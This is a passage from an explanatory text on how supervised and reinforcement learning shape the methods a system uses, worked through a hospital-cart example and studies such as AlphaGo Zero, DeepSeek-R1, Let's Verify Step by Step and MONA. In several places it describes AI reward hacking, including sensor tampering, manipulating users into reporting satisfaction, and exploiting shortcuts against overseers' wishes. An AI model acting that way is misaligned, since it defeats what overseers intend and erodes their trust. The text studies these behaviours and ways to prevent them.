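AlphaGo had still learned from people, so its successor was a better test. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and had no human games to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

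AlphaGo Zero also differed from that version in its network and its search, so the match alone doesn't show what the human games contributed. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves. It played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train, even though AlphaGo Zero's network predicted human moves less accurately.

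A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, a program that used much the same algorithm but also human data. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually preferred previously unknown variations. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, much later in its training.

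AlphaGo Zero complicates the contrast with supervised learning because it also learned from labels, which its own search produced. In each position, the search produced move probabilities that were usually better than the network's own. Training then adjusted the network to match them, using the same logarithmic loss that a cart could use to copy porters. The results of its games determined which positions counted as good. AlphaGo Zero was free to find new moves because it imitated its own search instead of a human demonstrator.

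Go also has advantages that a hospital lacks, which made it safer to give the program that freedom. The program could only place a stone or pass, the rules excluded illegal moves, and no legal move could hurt anybody. The score also captured exactly what the designers wanted.

### New methods in language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes out its working and an answer, and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward depends only on the answer, so it leaves the model to decide the means, which here is the working.

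*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the usual algorithm. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

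*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out two limits of this method. Every step in an answer gets the same number, so a mistake in the working gets credit if the final answer is right. And if all the answers in a group are wrong, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem, much like the cart that never tries the fire door. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* adds that useful rewards are especially rare when a model has never seen a subject or style of reasoning.

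Such training may find new methods, as in Go, or only make a model use methods it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it mostly makes a model use methods it already had. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right. Many attempts can reveal a method that a model rarely uses. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

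The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows the results for one 7-billion-parameter model at different stages of training, on competition mathematics problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
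| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In another comparison, the original model solved 23 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition when given enough attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. On a set of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original solved 19 of those 20.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the working for some of the hardest problems. In one set, each model had answered 25 such problems correctly at least once. The original model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of them and the trained model to 23, so guessing does not explain much of the result there. The coding results followed the same pattern, and a program that passes every test is harder to guess.

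The evidence that training narrows what a model can do is weaker than the evidence that it adds little. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, three produced models that solved more of the test problems in 256 attempts than the original model did, by at most 0.6 percentage points. Longer training with GRPO produced the clearer decline in the table.

Yue and colleagues suggest that the difference from Go comes from the starting policy and the number of possible actions. AlphaGo Zero could start with random moves because every game still ended with a winner. A language model that started with random words would almost never produce a correct proof, so it has to start from what it learned by predicting text. Answers that differ greatly from what it learned are mostly nonsense and score 0, so training rarely rewards them.

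Training a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, which is supervised learning, did add new methods. In these experiments, then, examples expanded the range of methods a model could use, while rewards selected among those it already had. This is the reverse of what the usual view would lead us to expect, in which supervised learning prescribes the means and reinforcement learning leaves them to the system.

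Wen and colleagues disagree. In a reply cited in *G3PO* (2026), they argue that rewarding correct answers can implicitly encourage correct reasoning. This is plausible even though the reward depends only on the answer, because sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. But their claim is about how well the model reasons, and a model could reason better without using any method that was new to it.

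*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the claim more directly, arguing that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities. A curriculum sets the order of the training problems, typically from easier to harder. This could help with problems on which every attempt fails, because what the model learns from an easier problem may help it solve a harder one.

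*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) still summarises recent analyses as suggesting that reward training often sharpens solutions the original model could already reach. "Often" seems about right, because Yue and colleagues tested models of at most 32 billion parameters, which mostly answered each problem in one go without trying things out and seeing the results. They left open whether much more training would change the result, and they expected better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment to help. AlphaGo Zero shows that reinforcement learning can find new methods.

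Whether training finds a method or selects one also depends on how many attempts count. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution after an astronomical number of tries. Selection alone can change a machine's behavior a great deal. The cart that started with the porters' policy never found a fourth route. It had used the fire door only as a lapse, on one trip in 100, but reward training made that its normal way to the laboratory.

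## What lies between copying actions and rewarding results?

A cart that first learns to copy porters and then trains on delivery times has learned from both examples and a score. Most current language models also learn from both, and engineers can choose how much weight to give each. Any supervised learning problem can be recast as a reinforcement learning problem by rewarding the machine for matching the examples, but the reverse is not always possible.

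### Converting one kind into the other

A reward of 1 point for taking the porter's route turns copying into reinforcement learning, but it doesn't quite reproduce the logarithmic loss, because the cart would score best by taking the corridor every time. *GFT* (2026) shows that ordinary supervised training is exactly equivalent to giving a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, then dividing each reward by the probability that the policy gave to that action. If the policy takes the fire door 1% of the time, a match there earns 100 points, while a match in the corridor earns about 1.1. These weights make up for how rarely the cart tries the door, so the cart again learns to match the porters' frequencies.

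Barto and Dietterich see little reason to do this, because it makes the problem harder. Labels don't depend on what the learner does, so engineers can work out from the porters' record how every possible choice would have scored, and can reuse the record as often as they like. In this sense, supervised learning is a special case of learning from scores, in which the learner doesn't need to explore.

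The reverse conversion fails in general because, as Barto and Dietterich explain, a supervised learner tries to reproduce a whole function, while a reinforcement learner looks for the input with the highest reward. Suppose the hospital trains a program to predict how long each route takes, and the cart then chooses the route with the shortest prediction. One program predicts 6, 4 and 5 minutes for the corridor, the lobby and the fire door. It is wrong only about the fire door, so its average squared error over the porters' trips is 0.04. Another predicts 9, 7 and 6 minutes, each three minutes too long, so its average squared error is 9. Yet only the second program leads the cart to the quickest route, the fire door.

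In long tasks, the learner's own choices affect which situations it meets, which is why errors can compound. Algorithms that learn value functions are close to supervised learning because they train on pairs of a situation and a value, but no teacher supplies the values.

Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) describe the relationship differently in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, but their description is compatible with Barto and Dietterich's argument, because something still has to find the optimised data, and supervised learning alone doesn't.

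### Copying only what worked

One simple way to combine the two kinds of learning is to discard the examples that turned out badly and copy the rest. If the hospital keeps only trips under five minutes, 11 remain, ten through the lobby and one through the fire door. A cart that copies them uses the lobby 91% of the time and the fire door 9%, and never uses the corridor. If the limit were four minutes, only the fire door trip would remain, and the cart would always go that way. The porters still supply every example, but a small change in the test of success can completely change the means the machine uses.

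With language models, the examples often come from the model itself. In one form of expert iteration, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program keeps the correct ones, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes several such methods as supervised fine-tuning in which each example's weight depends on its reward. Ordinary fine-tuning is then the case where the examples are fixed and every reward is 1.

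Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain how filtered copying relates to maximising reward. Let R(τ) be 1 if an attempt τ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let p(τ) be the probability of that attempt under the policy in training, and q(τ) its probability under the policy that produced the data. The expected reward is the average, over attempts from the original policy, of

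R(τ) × p(τ) / q(τ)

Because x is never less than 1 + ln x, this average is at least the average of R(τ) ln p(τ) plus a constant. Failures contribute nothing to the second average, so maximising it is the same as minimising the logarithmic loss on the successes. Training on filtered examples therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound becomes looser as the new policy moves away from the one that produced the data.

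Qin and Springenberg give an example with two levers. The left one pays out half the time and the right one always does. If the data contain equal numbers of pulls on each, twice as many successes come from the right lever as from the left. A policy that copies the successes pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time and wins 5/6 of the time. Always pulling the right lever would be better, but would have an infinite loss because some of the recorded successes came from the left.

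Repeating the cycle with fresh attempts would double the odds in favour of the right lever each time, so they would reach 32 to 1 after five rounds. Qin and Springenberg instead give more weight to examples that have become more likely under the policy during training. In the lever problem, this leads to the best policy without any new data.

They also used their method to fine-tune a language model on 1,000 worked solutions. The model solved 20 of the 30 problems (66.7%) in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 17 (56.7%) after ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found that the weighted version sometimes did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The practical benefit is therefore less certain than the mathematical connection.

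### Learning the score from people

When no program can check a result, engineers can train a reward model to predict how people would judge it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually compare two outputs and choose the better one. A common assumption is that the probability of their preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score that the reward model has to learn. If a ward manager prefers corridor trips to lobby trips 88% of the time, the corridor's score should be about 2 higher. The cart then trains by reinforcement learning on these scores.

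What people see determines how much their comparisons specify the means. A manager who sees only delivery times will probably favour quick trips, so the cart will learn to use the fire door. A manager who watches films of the trips can object to the fire door, and the reward model can learn to penalise its use without anybody writing a rule.

Engineers could skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to people's choices. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2026) investigated why training a reward model first often works better. They found most support for the explanation that judging an output can be simpler than producing one. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from people's choices, and reinforcement learning has to consider only policies that are best under such a rule. This reduces the data needed, but people direct the policy only through what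 the reward model has learned.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. The algorithm uses the same hospital record as imitation does, but looks for scores that would explain the porters' choices. Suppose porters take each route with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the route's score. The frequency of each choice then implies that the corridor scores about 2.2 more than the lobby and 4.5 more than the fire door. The corridor is the slowest route but scores highest, so the inferred scores reflect something other than speed.

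The record of the porters' routes fits more than one explanation. The porters may have been avoiding visitors, or they may have been keeping to the route they learned first. In a new building, the cart could choose different routes depending on which explanation it inferred. A cart with an inferred reward can also choose actions that nobody demonstrated, so this method leaves more of the choice to the cart than copying does, even though people supply the same examples.

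### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Engineers often limit how far reinforcement learning can take a system from a reference policy, π₀, which is usually the policy it started with. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions that the new policy, π, takes. It is 0 if the two policies are the same. With a penalty of strength β, the system maximises

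Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

At the best policy, moving a tiny amount of probability from one route to another cannot improve the total. This means that r(a) − β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) must have the same value for every route the policy uses. Rearranging gives

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β)

Each route's share is its share in the reference policy multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then scaled so that all the shares add up to 1.

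Suppose the porters' policy is the reference and the reward is minus the time in minutes. If β is 1, the corridor's weight is 0.89 × e^−6 ≈ 0.0022, the lobby's is 0.10 × e^−4 ≈ 0.0018, and the fire door's is 0.01 × e^−3 ≈ 0.0005. After the weights are scaled to sum to 1, the fire door's share is about 11%. The table gives rounded figures for other values of β.

| β | Corridor | Public lobby | Fire door |
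| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Porters' policy | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 53% | 39% |
| 0.25 | Under 0.1% | 15% | 84% |

β therefore acts as a numerical setting for how strongly the porters' example directs the cart's means. A high value keeps the cart close to the porters' habits, and a low value lets it pursue speed. But β applies to good and bad habits alike. No value gives the cart a rule such as "use the lobby only when a bed blocks the corridor".

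If no porter had ever used the fire door, its share would be 0 in the reference policy and would stay at 0 for every β. But trained networks rarely give an action a probability of exactly 0. If the reference policy gave the fire door one chance in a million, with the other routes almost unchanged, its share would rise to about 18% at β = 0.1. With a weak penalty, training can therefore make an action common even if it was too rare to notice in the starting policy.

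*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the formula as a way of updating beliefs, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. It argues that maximising reward alone is a flawed objective for language models because it makes their outputs lose too much variety, much as if the cart used the fire door every time.

A value of β means little without the scale of the reward. If the hospital measured trips in seconds instead of minutes, it would need a β 60 times as large to get the same policy. Published values also vary widely. After supervised fine-tuning, *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) used 0.12 and *KnowGPO* (2026) used 0.01.

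It also matters whether the reference policy stays fixed. Suppose the hospital trains the cart to the optimum at β = 1, makes the resulting policy the new reference and trains the cart again. The factors multiply, so two rounds have the same effect as one at β = 0.5, and four the same as one at β = 0.25. The fire door's share would rise to 11%, then 39%, and reach 84% after the fourth round. A penalty with a moving reference can slow the change in means without limiting how far it goes.

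### How DeepSeek-R1 learned

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two language models trained with different combinations of examples and rewards. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a model that had learned to predict text and trained it by reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. It skipped the fine-tuning because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the working and answer were in the required format.

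R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its working grew longer, and it increasingly checked its steps and tried alternatives, although DeepSeek had not rewarded either habit directly. The working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

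For R1 itself, DeepSeek used four stages. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives the amount of data in the third.

| Stage | Method | What DeepSeek specified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Supervised fine-tuning | Thousands of examples of working in a readable, conversational style |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning | Correct answers, the required format and working in the right language |
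| 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | About 600,000 correct answers from the stage 2 model, and 200,000 examples of other tasks |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning | The stage 2 rewards, plus scores for helpfulness and harmlessness |

DeepSeek's language reward directed the means, because it scored the share of words in the working that were in the intended language. It slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the working easier to read.

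In the last stage, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, so it did not constrain the working. The reward model for harmlessness scored the whole response, including the working. Both scores were used in the same stage of reinforcement learning, so a reader could not tell from the name of the method which parts of the model's behaviour they covered.

The helpfulness scores also relied less on human judgment than the term "human preferences" suggests, because DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair of responses four times. DeepSeek trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs. It used the preference-based scores only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

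### Recipes from 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a newer training method. DeepSeek began by training specialist models for particular domains, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Length penalties helped produce versions that reasoned briefly or at greater length. For tasks that a program could not easily check, the model judged its own outputs against written criteria, which replaced the usual reward model and required only a small set of human judgements. Written criteria can cover the means as well as the result, so people can use them to give more direction than a simple check of the answer allows.

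DeepSeek then combined the specialists' abilities in one model by on-policy distillation. The model being trained generates its own answers, and the specialists provide their probabilities for each next token. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek trained the model to match these probabilities across the whole vocabulary. This stage replaced the reinforcement learning stage on a mixture of tasks that DeepSeek had used for the previous model.

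The method resembles DAgger because the learner produces the situations and a teacher provides the right output for each. *Why do we need RLHF* cites a study in which a model followed instructions better after training on its own outputs, with a larger model as teacher, than after ordinary fine-tuning. The specialists' probabilities specify the means word by word. But the specialists developed some of those means through reinforcement learning, so people at DeepSeek did not necessarily choose them.

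*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models, three of which went through supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from other companies' models, and for part of this stage the developers kept attempts without checking whether they were correct. People may therefore have had little say in what a model copies, even when its last training stage consists of copying, so such systems are easy to misdescribe.

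### How far each method moves a model

Training a model on a new task can damage its older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on three language tasks and one robot task. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. At similar levels of success on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

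Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far training moved each model, as measured by the KL divergence on the new task. They tested the idea on a small network that judged whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. For a picture of a 4, the network could answer with any even digit. The supervised examples used one arbitrary pattern of correct answers, while the reward accepted any correct answer. A curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. For language models, the figure was 71%.

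The choice of examples mattered more than the algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose correct labels as close as possible to the small network's original behaviour, supervised learning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On a science task, a language model that copied only its own correct answers changed about as little as one trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. This suggests that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its starting policy because it trains on the model's own attempts.

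They also proved that, with a pass-or-fail reward and under certain conditions, a common type of reinforcement learning ends at the successful policy closest to the starting one. Suppose the hospital gives the cart 1 point for a trip of under five minutes and 0 otherwise. The closest successful policy keeps the porters' ten-to-one preference for the lobby over the fire door, and its KL divergence from their policy is 2.2. Supervised training on examples that all use the fire door would make the cart just as successful but with a divergence of 4.6, so in this case reinforcement learning preserves more of the porters' means.

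This tendency only helps choose between equally successful policies, so it would not keep the cart away from the fire door if the reward depended on minutes.

The evidence that reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to the starting model is stronger than the evidence that this distance explains forgetting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the distance a powerful instrument for estimating forgetting, which may be too strong. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, but the correlation between distance and forgetting was only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. Shenfeld and colleagues had tested only moderately sized models and could not explain why a larger distance would damage old abilities.

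### From most to least direction

The table lists the methods in rough order, starting with those that specify the means most fully. The order can change, since a reward that scores every step can specify more than a few vague examples do. Staged recipes such as DeepSeek's combine methods from several rows. The last column shows how often the hospital cart would use the fire door if nothing blocked its way.

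| Method | What people specify | What they leave open | Use of the fire door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation with corrections, as in DAgger | Actions in recorded situations and in those the learner reaches | Actions in situations that never came up in training | 1% |
| Plain imitation | Actions in recorded situations | Actions in all other situations | 1% |
| Imitation filtered by result | A test of success and a source of examples | Any means that the source uses and the test accepts | 9% if trips must take under five minutes |
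| Reward learned from demonstrations | Examples and an assumption about how demonstrators choose | Any means that score well, including new ones | Never, if the cart always takes the best-scoring route |
| Reward learned from preferences | Judgements of which attempts are better | Any means that score well, including new ones | Depends on what the judges see |
| Reward for speed, with a penalty for leaving the porters' policy | A score, a reference policy and β | Means whose extra reward outweighs the penalty | 11% at β = 1 and 84% at β = 0.25 |
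| Reward for speed alone | A score | Any means that the available actions allow | Nearly always |

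## When does judging each step work better than judging the result?

The name of a training method doesn't specify what the people or programs giving the feedback look at, which matters a great deal for the means a machine uses. They judge only the final result in outcome-based feedback, but judge each step on its own merits in process-based feedback. For example, a hospital could score its cart on delivery time alone, or a supervisor could watch the trip and mark each stretch, from the ward to the lift and from the lift past the lobby doors.

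In process-based feedback, the supervisor marks a cart down for using a fire door because it is a fire door, however quickly the trip ended. Scoring every step is not enough to make feedback process-based. A value function scores every situation, but its scores are forecasts of future rewards, so a cart that follows it will still head for the fire door.

### The case for judging steps

In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought argued that developers should prefer process-based feedback. They pointed out that people already trust many things because of how they were made. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen a series of similar telescopes succeed.

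One of their reasons was that some tasks don't produce results soon enough to train on. A developer who wants a system to predict a vaccine's effects over several decades cannot wait that long for training data. Their other reason was safety. They expected that capable systems trained on results would eventually find it easier to raise their scores by bad means, such as tampering with sensors, than by doing the task well.

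The approach depends on breaking a long task into short pieces that make sense separately. Stuhlmüller and Byun's example is a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. The person defines the question precisely, searches for studies, checks whether each one is a randomised trial with a low risk of bias, done on similar people, discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. People can demonstrate or judge each piece without finding out whether the supplements helped anyone.

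Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most systems to mix the two kinds of feedback. They conceded that training a whole system on its result can almost always improve it by any single measure. But this training changes the pieces until they no longer have clear jobs of their own, so nobody can check them separately. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole had already replaced more structured ones.

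### A comparison on school mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two methods on a language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems, each with a worked solution and a whole-number answer. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 7,100 of the problems and tested it on 1,319 others.

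They measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one wrong step, as judged by human raters, who checked 200 such problems per model. Trace errors are more worrying for safety, because a program can easily discard wrong answers but can't easily find bad working behind right ones.

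The most process-based method used supervised learning to train the model to copy the worked solutions. The most outcome-based method used only five worked examples, followed by expert iteration with 96 attempts at each problem. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions and gave the most common answer.

| Training | Labelling per question | Wrong answers | Bad working behind right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
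| Copying worked solutions | Hundreds of tokens | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | 1 to 4 tokens | 23.5% | 19.8% |

Rewarding the model for correct final answers taught it to reach them almost as well as training on full solutions did, with a tiny fraction of the labelling. But it was worse at teaching the model to reason soundly. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask six times a day. The model stated that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and gave the correct answer, 12.

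The figures for bad working are noisy because the raters often disagreed. The rates are 4.8% for copying and 7.9% for rewarding answers if both raters must find an error for it to count, and 18.0% and 31.7% if one rater is enough. Copying has the lower rate either way, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Uesato and colleagues also rewarded right answers in a model that had already been trained to copy solutions. Its wrong answers fell to 20.2%, while its bad working rose to 12.1%, though that rise was not statistically significant.

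### How a model trained on answers came to check steps

The team then trained two types of reward model to choose the best of the 96 solutions. One type learned from results and predicted, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. For the other type, human raters marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and the model learned from these labels to predict whether the working was correct so far.

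The predictions of the reward model trained on results agreed with the raters' labels for steps more often (85% of the time) than with the result labels it was trained on (77%).

To see how this can happen, suppose four solutions begin with the same correct line and three of them reach the right answer. The labels based on results mark that line as bad in the fourth solution, even though it is correct. Because the first line is the same in all four, the reward model's best prediction after it is a 75% chance of success each time. If any prediction above 50% counts as a "correct" verdict, the reward model's verdicts on that line match the step labels in all four solutions and the result labels in only three. Once a mistake appears in the fourth solution, the chance of success drops, and so does the prediction. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the reward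 model than working out the answer.

This reward model was nearly as useful as the one trained on steps.

| What the language model trained on | What the reward model trained on | Wrong answers | Bad working behind right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked solutions | Results | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Results | 16.6% | 12.4% |
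| Its own solutions with the highest reward model scores | Results | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Worked solutions, then its own with the highest scores | Results | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Worked solutions, then its own with the best-scoring steps | Steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the fourth row, people labelled no steps beyond the five worked examples, yet bad working was less than half as common as in the third row. The only difference between the two rows is that a reward model, rather than a check of the answer, chose the solutions to copy.

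Mathematics is unusually favourable to this effect, because a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker where bad conduct raises the score, as when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. The hospital's cart is such a case. Going through the fire door makes a trip quicker, so a reward model trained on delivery times would learn to score that route highly.

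### Exceptions in both directions

Uesato and colleagues concluded that supervised methods tend to be process-based and reinforcement learning tends to be outcome-based, which supports the usual pairing of the first with procedures and the second with results. But they describe exceptions to both tendencies. Reinforcement learning gives feedback on the process if it uses a reward model trained on steps, as in the last row of the table. Supervised learning becomes largely outcome-based if developers filter the examples by result, as with the cart that copies only trips of under five minutes. Uesato and colleagues' own outcome-based method worked this way, although they classed it as pure reinforcement learning.

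A trained model depends on the whole procedure that supplies its data, which the training code often doesn't fully describe. For example, a rater told to judge each stretch of a cart's trip might look at the delivery time first and mark every stretch of a quick trip as good. The training code would be the same if the rater judged each stretch separately.

### More labels and harder problems

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for judging steps. The OpenAI team used MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K, and paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, roughly 80 times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues had.

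The team used the labels to train a reward model, which then picked one solution to each problem from as many as 1,860. It scored each solution by multiplying together its estimates of the probability that each step was correct. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.99 for every step scores about 0.90, but if one of those probabilities drops to 0.1, the score falls to about 0.09. The solutions it picked had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 200 questions from new science and mathematics exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on results and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

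Those two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the team also ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. The large reward model labelled the steps in place of people, and the small models trained on identical solutions with different labels. Those trained on step labels did better than those trained on result labels at every amount of data. This held even when the large reward model also labelled the results, so that a correct answer reached through faulty working no longer counted as a success.

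The labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. For a correct solution, the two kinds of label contain the same information, and for a wrong one, the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues believe that this explains the advantage of step labels. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so learning that another one has failed provides little information. If 95% of attempts fail, learning of one more failure provides about 0.07 bits, where a fair coin toss provides one bit, while learning which of ten equally likely steps was wrong provides 3.3 bits.

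They also suggest why Uesato and colleagues' two reward models had led to similar numbers of wrong answers. In their own experiments, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of result labels, and the step labels did better only as their number grew.

Safer methods sometimes make a system perform worse, and this loss in performance is called an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues describe the tax here as negative, since judging steps also produced more right answers than judging results. Their evidence supports this for choosing among finished solutions. But they did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so it could not learn what the reward model scored highly. They also did not measure how much faulty reasoning remained in the solutions with right answers.

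Step labels have also helped outside mathematics. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on tasks that require several tools in sequence, such as a web search followed by a calculation. Reward models trained on steps were better at picking the best attempt than those trained on results, by 19% for attempts from a base model and 11% for attempts from a fine-tuned one. A language model supplied the training labels, which makes step labels cheaper but replaces human judgement with the labelling model's.

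### What results can reveal about steps

Step labels are expensive, but Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that enough result labels can replace them under some conditions.

Results contain information about individual steps, even when the steps aren't timed separately. In a larger hospital, the cart might go down by the lift or the ramp, then cross by the corridor or the lobby, while the hospital records only the total time. The trip takes 6 minutes by the lift and the corridor, 8 by the ramp and the corridor, and 4 by the lift and the lobby. The ramp therefore takes two minutes longer than the lift, and the lobby takes two minutes less than the corridor. A trip by the ramp and the lobby should take 6 minutes, even though the hospital has no record of one.

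Jia and colleagues' general method looks for the step rewards, r̂, whose sums come closest to the recorded totals. It minimises

Σ (r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − R)²

where each s is a situation, each a is the action taken there, H is the number of steps and R is the total reward for the trip. The outer sum covers all the recorded trips. An algorithm that needs a reward at every step can then use r̂. With n recorded trips, the error in predicting how well a new policy will do is at most of the order of

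H^(3/2) × √(C / n)

apart from a logarithmic factor. C measures how well the record covers the new policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the recorded trips did. If the new policy always takes the ramp but only 2% of the recorded trips did, C is at least 50. The hospital then needs 50 times as many records as it would if C were 1. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the number of records it needs by eight.

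C counts single actions, which is surprising because earlier analyses of learning from totals usually required the record to cover whole trips. The number of possible trips can grow exponentially with their length.

The proof assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards, that the true rewards are among the candidates and that the learner works from an existing record. For learners that have to gather their own data instead, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a problem that is easy with feedback at every step and hard with feedback only at the end.

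The coverage condition is also much harder to meet for language models. If each action is the next token, the situation is all the text so far, so the last situation contains nearly the whole answer. Covering single actions then means covering whole answers, and the advantage disappears.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem only covers how to divide one score among the steps that produced it. If the score is a delivery time in minutes, each step's reward will also be in minutes. The hospital also wants its cart to stay away from visitors, but that preference cannot be learned from delivery times, however many are collected.

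The automatic step labels that many developers use also measure results, even though they give feedback on each step. A program restarts an attempt many times from a given step and records how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues proved that the best policy stays the same if the reward for each action is its advantage, which is how much the action changes the expected total reward. Rewarding an action with the expected total itself can lead to a worse policy.

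### Approval in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to use human judgement of steps against plans that people would fail to detect. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Of the total that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises, MONA keeps only the immediate reward. It replaces the rest with a forecast by an overseer, so that the system maximises

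r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward, and A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in the future. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

A cart might discover that spending a minute wedging the fire door open saves three minutes on the next trip. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds −1 and 3, so wedging becomes more likely. With MONA, the cart gets −1 plus whatever the supervisor thinks a wedged door is worth. If the supervisor sees no use in a wedged door, they add nothing, and the cart learns to leave the door alone. The supervisor doesn't have to work out what the cart would have done next.

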